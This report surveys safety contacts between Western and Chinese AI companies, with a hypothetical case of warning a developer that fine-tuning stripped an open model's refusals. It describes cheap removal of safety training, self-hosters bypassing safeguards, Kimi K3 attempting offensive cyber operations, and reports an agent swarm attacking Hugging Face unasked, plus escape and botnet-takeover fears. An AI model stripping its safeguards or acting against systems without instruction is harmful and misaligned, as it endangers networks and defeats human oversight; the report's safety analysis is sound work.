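# Safety contacts and commitments between Western and Chinese AI companies

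## The companies, the kinds of contact and a case to follow

Developers in the United States, Europe and China build similar AI models, which pose similar dangers. A model may help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or it may act on its own and do damage that nobody ordered. Safety contacts between Western and Chinese AI companies are the ways these companies make promises about such dangers, discuss them and inform one another of them. Most of this contact is public and general. Companies sign similar voluntary commitments, researchers read each other's papers, and staff meet at conferences. The companies have few direct ways to tell one another that a particular model is dangerous.

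Rivalry accounts for much of the gap. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to protect its lead. Both also call for cooperation with China on safety. So any exchange of safety information is between firms that are trying to keep other secrets from each other.

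### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numerical values it acquires in training, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that users can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on a small set of examples. Developers usually still keep the original training data and methods secret, as the Vietnamese outlet CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) notes of the latest Chinese releases.

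Red-teaming means trying to make a model do harm, as a criminal might, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A safety framework is a developer's published account of the risks it tests for, the level of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model reaches that level.

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or they can run a safeguard classifier alongside it. The classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks anything in a forbidden category. It is part of the developer's online service, so once the weights are public, a person who downloads them can run the model without it. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but it can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety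 training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models but object when a competitor does it to them. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the developers responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from distillation.

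### The developers

OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both companies favour closed frontier models. Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* counts both firms' leading systems as closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and both Meta and the chip designer Nvidia argue for openness. The best-known European developer is Mistral AI of Paris, which publishes the weights of many of its models and reserves others for paying customers.

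Most Chinese laboratories publish both code and weights, according to Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Six of them come up most often:

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, makes the V4 family of models and publishes their weights.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, on which other developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models by March 2026. Many Qwen models are open, but the newest flagship is not.
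- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. Its first models were closed; it now publishes weights, those of Kimi K3.1 Pro most recently.
- Zhipu AI, which also uses the name Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has published weights for several, including GLM-5.2.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. It published a preview of Hy4 openly in August 2026 and has promised the weights of the full version without giving a date.
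- Baidu, the search company, makes ERNIE. Its chief executive argued for closed models until the company released ERNIE 4.5 openly in June 2025.

ByteDance, Huawei, MiniMax and StepFun also publish capable open models.

The word "open" describes a release more reliably than a company. Alibaba said in August 2026 that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series. Three months later it offered Qwen4-Max Preview by subscription only and announced no plan to open it, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. The American companies OpenAI and Google are generally closed, but both have published weights for smaller models. Open releases can also carry conditions. Very large operators, for example, need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who plans to test a model or warn its maker therefore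 first needs to know the exact version and its licence.

Chinese models are not far behind American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing office, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). It later judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of the previous December (CAISI, 2026). These are one government's measurements of a rival country's products, but if they are roughly right, a Chinese developer faces a given danger about six to eight months after an American one has had to deal with it. That delay is a good part of the practical case for exchange, because the American firm's lessons are still recent when the Chinese firm needs them.

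### Five kinds of contact

People use "cooperation" for everything from signing a commitment to making a phone call, so it helps to ask what passes from one company to the other.

| Kind of contact | What passes | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | A statement of what the firm will do | Outsiders gain a text to hold the firm to |
| Conversation | Opinions, concerns and names | Each side learns whom to approach and what worries the other |
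| Document | A written method, policy or test result | The reader can check the work or copy it |
| Access to a model | The ability to run it and question it | The tester can find faults that the developer missed |
| Warning about an incident | News of a specific danger, sent to someone who can act | The recipient can limit the harm |

Companies on both sides have made many public promises, but signing one provides no information about any particular model. The main texts are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 (the Seoul commitments) and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed that December through China's AI industry alliance (the Alliance commitments).

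When Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, a US-led body of companies and civil-society groups, Partnership on AI (2018) announced that Baidu's staff would sit in working groups, including one on safety-critical AI. Baidu was the only Chinese member. It later withdrew, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which left the body with no Chinese company.

Companies can read each other's published documents without having any relationship. Tencent released safety results with Hy4 in November 2026. It said that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, that its own security experts had found no outstanding offensive risk, and that the model scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biological experiments. A Western safety team can read these results but cannot confirm them from the published figures alone, because the tests were Tencent's own and no independent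 ones had appeared when CafeF reported the release.

Western laboratories can download open Chinese models and test them for months without asking permission, but Chinese laboratories cannot do the same with Claude or GPT, because their makers keep the weights private and restrict use from China. The dispute over distillation makes this imbalance harder to change. A long series of probing questions from a Chinese address could be a safety test or an attempt to copy the model, and the company may struggle to tell which.

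A warning cannot wait for a reader to come across it, as a document can, so it needs a named recipient and some shared idea of what deserves a warning. The US and Chinese governments face the same problem with the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". After the two presidents met again in November, the scope and operation of the arrangement remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that there is also a more basic problem, because neither country's leading companies now supply the information that such a channel would have to carry.

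### Timeline

- October 2018: Baidu joined the Partnership on AI as its first Chinese member.
- May 2024: AI companies announced the Seoul commitments.
- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Alliance commitments.
- June 2025: Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 openly, a sign of how far Chinese developers had moved towards open weights.
- May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, and Chinese officials said afterwards that the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI.
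- July 2026: American and British government testers published findings on the safeguards of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.
- September 2026: Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of distilling its models.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, which the White House calls "super intelligence" incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports.
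- November 2026: Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm exhibited beside Chinese companies at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).
- November 16, 2026: The US government announced limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres.
- November 19, 2026: The chip rule took effect, and on the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

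### The case

Suppose the safety team at a US laboratory downloads a Chinese developer's open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a small set of examples, with a few hours' work. The model now gives competent help with a dangerous task it used to refuse. The team wants to tell the developer about this.

The case is hypothetical, but its elements are plausible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The model seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but CAISI added that people who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are. A week later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint study of Moonshot's model, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026),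 which reported that the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting offensive operations. The model was moderately skilled. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, it completed all the steps in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

The team holds four things that it might send.

1. A written summary of two pages. It identifies the model and version, describes the modification and the resulting help in general terms, and gives the team's view of how serious the danger is. It contains no test questions and no code.
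2. The unpublished test results, together with the test questions. With these the developer could repeat the experiment and later check whether a repair had worked. Detailed questions about a dangerous task can themselves teach something, however, and a test loses its value once its questions find their way into a model's training data.
3. The code of a safeguard classifier that the laboratory runs on its own service. The developer could adapt it for its own online chatbot. It would do nothing for copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and anyone who studied the code could look for requests that slip past it.
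4. User chat logs: conversations from the laboratory's own service in which people asked for the same kind of help. They show how real users word and disguise such requests, which invented questions often miss. They also contain the words, and perhaps the identities, of people who never expected a foreign company to read them.

The two-page summary is the safest item to send, but it is probably the least persuasive. A developer that receives criticism from an American competitor has some reason to suspect a commercial motive, and nothing in the summary would let its engineers see the fault for themselves. The test results would show them the fault, but sending the results would also reveal the questions. If the team published everything, it wouldn't need to find a recipient, but people who want the dangerous help would read it too.

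Timing limits what any of the four can achieve. Nobody can recall weights that others have already copied, so in this case the developer can only protect its own service, alert the companies that host the model and improve the next version. A warning before the weights are published could do more. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. It opened Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Outsiders therefore had eleven or twelve days to test the model, find the right person at Moonshot and make a case for delay.

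## What company leaders on each side say about working together

A safety team with eleven days to warn a Chinese developer needs to know whether anyone there wants to hear from it, and whether its own managers would let it write. Company leaders' public statements are only partial evidence, because most of them are about governments. An American chief executive who calls for cooperation with China usually means an agreement between the two governments, and could still forbid his staff to send anything to a Chinese competitor.

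A founder's remark at a conference commits nobody else in the company, so a published policy, which commits more people, is better evidence of a company's intentions. An action such as hiring outside testers is better evidence than either because it costs money.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet,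 a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order. Under the plan, governments rather than companies would deal with China.

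Amodei also thinks China moving ahead in AI would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese firms from using foreign data centres remotely, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wants American companies to slow down without the country losing its lead, and he expects these controls to protect that lead.

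He has also ranked the agreements he hopes for by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. It would be harder to get rival governments to test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. If the dangerous task in the case of the fine-tuned model is biological, it falls under the agreement he considers easiest.

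In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the aim as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" and applauded the new incident channel between the two governments. He rejected a pause in AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also said Anthropic hopes to influence competitors by publishing safety methods that they then adopt. Chinese companies can read those publications too, so his strategy already favours this form of exchange.

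Anthropic shares Amodei's position on China. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, the company argues that democracies must lead in AI, that their main advantage is computing power, and that America should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei had already defended export controls in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, after DeepSeek's models first drew wide attention.

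Anthropic's managers would therefore probably ask whether any proposed exchange would help a Chinese laboratory build a more capable model. The two-page summary in the case should pass easily. The code for a safeguard classifier would be harder to get approved because it is a working piece of Anthropic's technology, even though its purpose is protective.

### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's proposal within days. ABC News reports that he called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would accept them too. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026), he asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and suggested in an interview that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

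Altman's tone towards China is warmer than Amodei's, but the two companies' policies on Chinese access and on the American lead are close.

Someone arranging an exchange may get further with Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, because the subject falls within her job. Two days before the September summit, she was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI and called communication between them a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Her remark was modest and concerned countries rather than laboratories.

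### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI also expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Their support is weak evidence of their views on China, because the proposal has three steps and China comes up mainly in the last. Hassabis, for example, might care mostly about the evaluators.

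Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call to slow down. This is weak evidence about whether Meta would join an exchange, since a company can oppose a slowdown and still respond to a warning about a dangerous model.

Nvidia's position is the most commercial. Associated Press reports that it has generally favoured some chip exports to China, so that developers there build on American technology, and a more open relationship on AI, because so many researchers work in China. Nvidia would profit from the sales. Trump also listens to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Forlini describes a call Trump made to Huang while Huang was on stage in September. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". Microsoft exhibited at the Wuzhen conference in November, which is evidence of a business interest in China but little evidence of whether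 its safety staff could share a test result.

### The employees' letter

Amodei took his title from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. They wanted to slow AI progress so that safety research could catch up, and they called for international pacing, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes. Anyone looking for staff sympathetic to coordination inside an American lab could start with the signatories, though signing the letter gives them no authority to send anything outside the company.

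The letter also prompted an argument about whether China needs to be involved at all. *America First* contends that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that is right, the United States needs China's agreement less than Amodei supposes. But a slowdown wouldn't help the safety team in the case, whose problem is a Chinese model that people can already download.

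### Zhipu

Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua University, said recently that recursive self-improvement will require countries to work together to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Li (2026) reported in November, in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, that Tang considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that he also thinks it creates new risks for human oversight.

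Tang's idea of cooperation is mostly openness. In a July letter to staff, he wrote that genuine security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence as part of that approach. Tang also wrote that the company was founded on the principle that AI should serve national strategic purposes. He seems to see no conflict between that principle and openness, but a Western company might.

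The same letter contains a safety plan, which OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* describes in detail. Tang wants Zhipu to build human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's value function, the internal standard by which it judges what to do, instead of adding safety measures to the outside. He announced spending on the order of ten billion yuan on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. The article argues that this research would let Zhipu check whether the values are operating, and that fine-tuning can remove a filter but can't reach values built in this deeply.

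The last claim is a hope about future models. CAISI found that people who host the current GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards. But the plan gives a Western safety team something concrete to discuss with Zhipu, because Tang's design fails if a few hours of fine-tuning can undo it. His engineers would have their own reasons to be interested in evidence that someone had done this to a Chinese model.

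### The other Chinese developers

For most of the other Chinese firms, actions are a better guide than speeches. Thorbecke lists several from the autumn of 2026:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with Hy4. It includes independent third-party evaluations of the gravest risks, which go beyond the company's own tests that CafeF described. Thorbecke counts Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to do this.
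- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing it, and published the weights in stages.

DeepSeek and Tencent look like the most promising companies to warn, because they pay outsiders to look for faults and so presumably have someone assigned to read the reports. Zhipu's staged release also helps, since it leaves more time for a warning before the weights are public.

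Chinese founders often speak in places the English-language press does not look first. Tang's July letter, for example, was an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed and the Chinese outlet Late Post reported. The lack of an English quotation from the head of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba or Baidu is therefore weak evidence of indifference. It is worth searching Chinese interviews and staff letters before concluding that a leader has said nothing.

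Chinese executives also have to consider what their government has said. On September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A founder who praised the essay that week would have contradicted him. Executives could safely repeat most of what Guo said the next day, when he was milder. He said that no country or enterprise could solve the problem alone and that safeguards must keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

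By November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Some readers take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for a slowdown.

### Do Chinese firms think self-improving AI is far off?

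In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, gives a reason why leaders on the two sides talk past each other. He accepts that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement. But they have limited computing power and progress more slowly, so he thinks they believe the "takeoff", the point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to control, is still a long way off. They see no crisis coming and want to go faster to close the gap with American models. He adds that Chinese founders don't call superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, as Altman did in 2015.

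Tang's statements support part of this. On September 17 he announced that an agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work of deploying a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on Chinese-made chips in two weeks, and that the system could now handle 3.2 times as much work. He said that a loop had begun in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model, and that each task an agent completes could become training material for its successor. But he said full recursive self-improvement was still far away, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OhmyNews reports that Tang thinks American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips so that models can train themselves.

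Other evidence fits Chan's account less well, because it suggests that some Chinese companies don't see self-improving AI as remote. Tang's July letter made fully self-training models a goal for the next two years. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) reports that 35 Chinese researchers published a map of five levels of self-improving AI in September.

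These facts need not conflict, because a laboratory may expect its models to do more and more of the training research and still doubt that this will lead to a runaway takeoff. jacquesthibs has a similar impression, that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Tang is an exception. According to OhmyNews, he cited a Google DeepMind paper to argue that 100 million copies of a human-level model, sharing what each one learns, would amount to a superintelligence, and that this many copies could exist within five years.

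Chan's causal claim is the weakest part, because a shortage of chips makes self-improvement harder but also gives a company a reason to try it. Zhipu's agent was getting more work out of scarce Chinese hardware, which is what a firm short of computing power most needs. But most of this evidence comes from one company, and Chan may be right about the others.

For anyone planning a conversation, Chan's practical advice is sounder than his explanation. He recommends that each country first acknowledge how the other sees AI risks, after which the two could look for dangers that both want to reduce. He points out that neither wants terrorists to create viruses with AI or runaway systems to break into its companies. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame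 and rank them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The warning in the case doesn't require agreement about takeoff, because it is about a model that already gives dangerous help.

### Does Amodei's language make contact harder?

Several people who share some of Amodei's aims think he has made contact harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, freelance policy adviser Falcucci says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he notes that it did not examine political leaders. He concedes that the case for export controls may be sound, but would emphasize what both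 countries stand to lose. Zvi makes a similar complaint about an earlier Amodei essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He agrees with the export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing leads to worse outcomes.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. In his view, Amodei would need to say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

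Amodei's best answer is that adversaries can make agreements without pretending to be friends, as rival powers did in the Cold War when they capped their missiles while each kept its deterrent. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Events since September partly support his view, because the two governments agreed on their incident channel less than two weeks after the essay appeared.

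Gentler wording might not have changed Beijing's response much. China Daily, a state newspaper, described the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk together as a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, even though Altman had just proposed a peace prize for Xi. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper also complained about chip restrictions and accusations of distillation, and said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. The policies seem to cause more offence than the wording, and Anthropic won't give them up. The wording could still matter between individual companies, because a safety researcher at Moonshot who receives a message from Anthropic has to justify answering it to colleagues who have read what Amodei wrote. A warning from a less prominent sender,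 or through a neutral body, may get a quicker answer.

### Can anyone check a Chinese promise?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, thinks agreements with China are useless. He said in September that China had "already rejected" a slowdown and that, unlike the Soviet Union's nuclear commitments, any commitment Beijing made on AI would be impossible to verify. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press.

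His point about rejection applies to both sides, since Trump had turned down the slowdown too. His point about verification is stronger, because much of AI development consists of software running inside private data centres, where a company could break a promise without outsiders noticing. Amodei admits the difficulty and regards embedded evaluators as the main way to make promises verifiable, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its companies, CNA notes. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that need both, and presents them as the best tools available for a very hard task. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, made a similar complaint, writing that substantive talks must wait until the United States shows that its safety rules work on American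 companies, the Associated Press reports.

Sacks is objecting to promises about how fast a country develops AI, but much safety exchange involves no such promise. In the case, the American team sends the developer a warning about a fault. If the developer says it has repaired the fault in the next version and publishes the weights, the team can download them, repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the model gives dangerous help again. The team can't check anything that stays inside the company, such as whether the developer held back a more dangerous model or passed the warning to someone who wanted to exploit it.

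## The Chinese bodies that foreign firms deal with

If nobody at the developer answers the safety team's message, the team can try an organisation that already knows the developer. The largest is China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). A government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the alliance's work and also tests Chinese models. The team could also try the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, which Brian Tse heads. The published roles of these bodies don't include the power to order a private company to repair a model. They can find the right person or call a meeting, and some can run tests.

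### The alliance and the ministry behind it

*China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) dates the alliance to October 2017, when it was founded by a group of institutions led by the state planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The industry ministry now matters most to a foreign company, because it oversees CAICT and guides the alliance, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) reports that CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat and that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Letters to the alliance therefore go to CAICT, a think tank under the ministry.

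The alliance describes itself as driven by the market and dominated by companies. Most of its members are companies; Luong and Arnold counted 511 among the 567 named members in March 2020. But state-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the 28 vice-chair seats, while making up only 9 percent of ordinary members. One vice-chair was China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state defence group that ran a competition with the alliance to promote "military-civil integration". An American company's lawyers will want to know about this link before its staff join a working group.

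Foreign companies could belong to the AIIA through their Chinese subsidiaries, at least in 2020. Luong and Arnold classed 27 of the member companies as subsidiaries of foreign organisations and one as a joint venture. Their brief doesn't list the 28, but one of its examples of a robotics member is Shanghai Fanuc, which carries the name of a Japanese robot maker. The count is old and isn't evidence that any Western frontier laboratory has joined. The AIIA is also easy to confuse with a smaller alliance that Shanghai formed in 2019. *Shanghai forms alliance for AI advantage* (He, 2019) reports that Microsoft's research centre in the city and the Swiss engineering group ABB were among that alliance's 22 members.

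The AIIA has a safety governance committee, and company staff sit on its expert panel. Bao Chenfu, who chairs Baidu's security technology committee and oversees its research on AI security, is the panel's deputy head, according to his profile on an industry association's website. A team with a warning about a Baidu model would do better to send it to him than to the alliance's general office.

The alliance's safety work consists largely of collecting good practice, drafting pledges and running tests. Besides the Alliance commitments, it has led a set of pledges on AI agents that 13 Chinese companies signed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, when OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves, caused a security scare in China, the alliance focused on the cloud companies that host it, gathering their practices and running security tests. That experience is relevant to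 the case because the hosts may need a warning as well as the developer.

### What CAICT's tests and certificates involve

CAICT has tested AI systems for outside companies since 2018. In 2024 it launched a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Companies register, and CAICT tests their models, issues certificates and publicises the results. CAICT ran the 2026 tests in June and July, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). They covered coding models, AI agents, smartphones with AI functions and the platforms companies use to build models.

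Companies participate at least partly for marketing. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, think being able to show customers a score is an important motive. A March 2024 headline announced that a Baidu cloud product had passed a CAICT assessment at the "highest level".

CAICT does give poor grades, however. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It put one model in its best category, "controllable risk", and rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. But according to ChinAI, most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous. For instance, CAICT reported that attacks designed to elicit harmful content raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers by 200 percent, but it didn't name the model. Anonymity presumably makes companies more willing to take part,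 but outsiders can't tell from such a finding which company to warn.

Chinese tests may count different things as unsafe than a Western reader would expect. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and CAICT's Fangsheng testing platform covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". In a joint test of DeepSeek R1, CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. Fangsheng also tests for some risks closer to Western concerns about losing control of AI, such as "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers and appeals by the model for its own rights.

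The tests that ChinAI describes include attacks with hostile prompts, but the testers never fine-tune the model first. A good CAICT grade is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fault in the case, which appears only after fine-tuning. The developer's engineers could hold a valid certificate and not know that the fault exists.

### Few dealings with foreign companies are on record

The most direct link to a Western company is through the World Internet Conference, which organises the annual Wuzhen meeting. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, co-leads one of its AI programmes with John Higgins of the Global Digital Foundation. The World Internet Conference (2025) lists the American chip designer AMD, Arm's Chinese affiliate and the British Standards Institution among the members. CAICT staff also contributed to the organisation's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety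 and Governance*, alongside Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and people from Alibaba Cloud.

In July 2025 CAICT issued a safety initiative for open-source models with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency, as City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports. CAICT also belongs to the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body that writes technical standards for connected devices.

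These dealings show that CAICT's staff are used to working on documents with foreigners. None of them involved a frontier laboratory or a fault in a particular model, so asking CAICT to pass on a warning about such a fault would probably be a new kind of request. CAICT's own publications provide some basis for it. A 2023 CAICT paper on large models recommended that experts from different countries explore testing methods together, while respecting each side's "political security".

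The best evidence of what CAICT and the alliance can achieve is a domestic pledge. The people drafting the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies directly before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but only Zhipu signed at the time. Seven months later, the alliance had its 17 signatures on a similar text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the direct approach, because a domestic pledge carries less political risk for a Chinese company than a foreign one, and because MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul text in early 2025. Still, no foreign organisation has gathered that many Chinese signatures at once.

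### Three alternatives

| Body | Authority | Technical skill | Access to companies | Closeness to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA and CAICT | Call members together, test models, award certificates | Regular tests, many of them about content and ordinary security | Widest; hundreds of members | Industry ministry oversees CAICT |
| CnAISDA | Represents China in talks abroad | Comes from its member institutions | Indirect, mainly through CAICT | Government backing, exact tie unclear |
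| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Leads an industry working group on safety tests | Strong on frontier risks | Good with large, established companies | Government-backed |
| Concordia AI | None over companies | Tests models and publishes risk reports | Personal contacts and events | Independent, but works with state bodies |

CnAISDA has the most official-sounding role. It debuted in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. An official of the state planning commission has confirmed that the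 government backs it.

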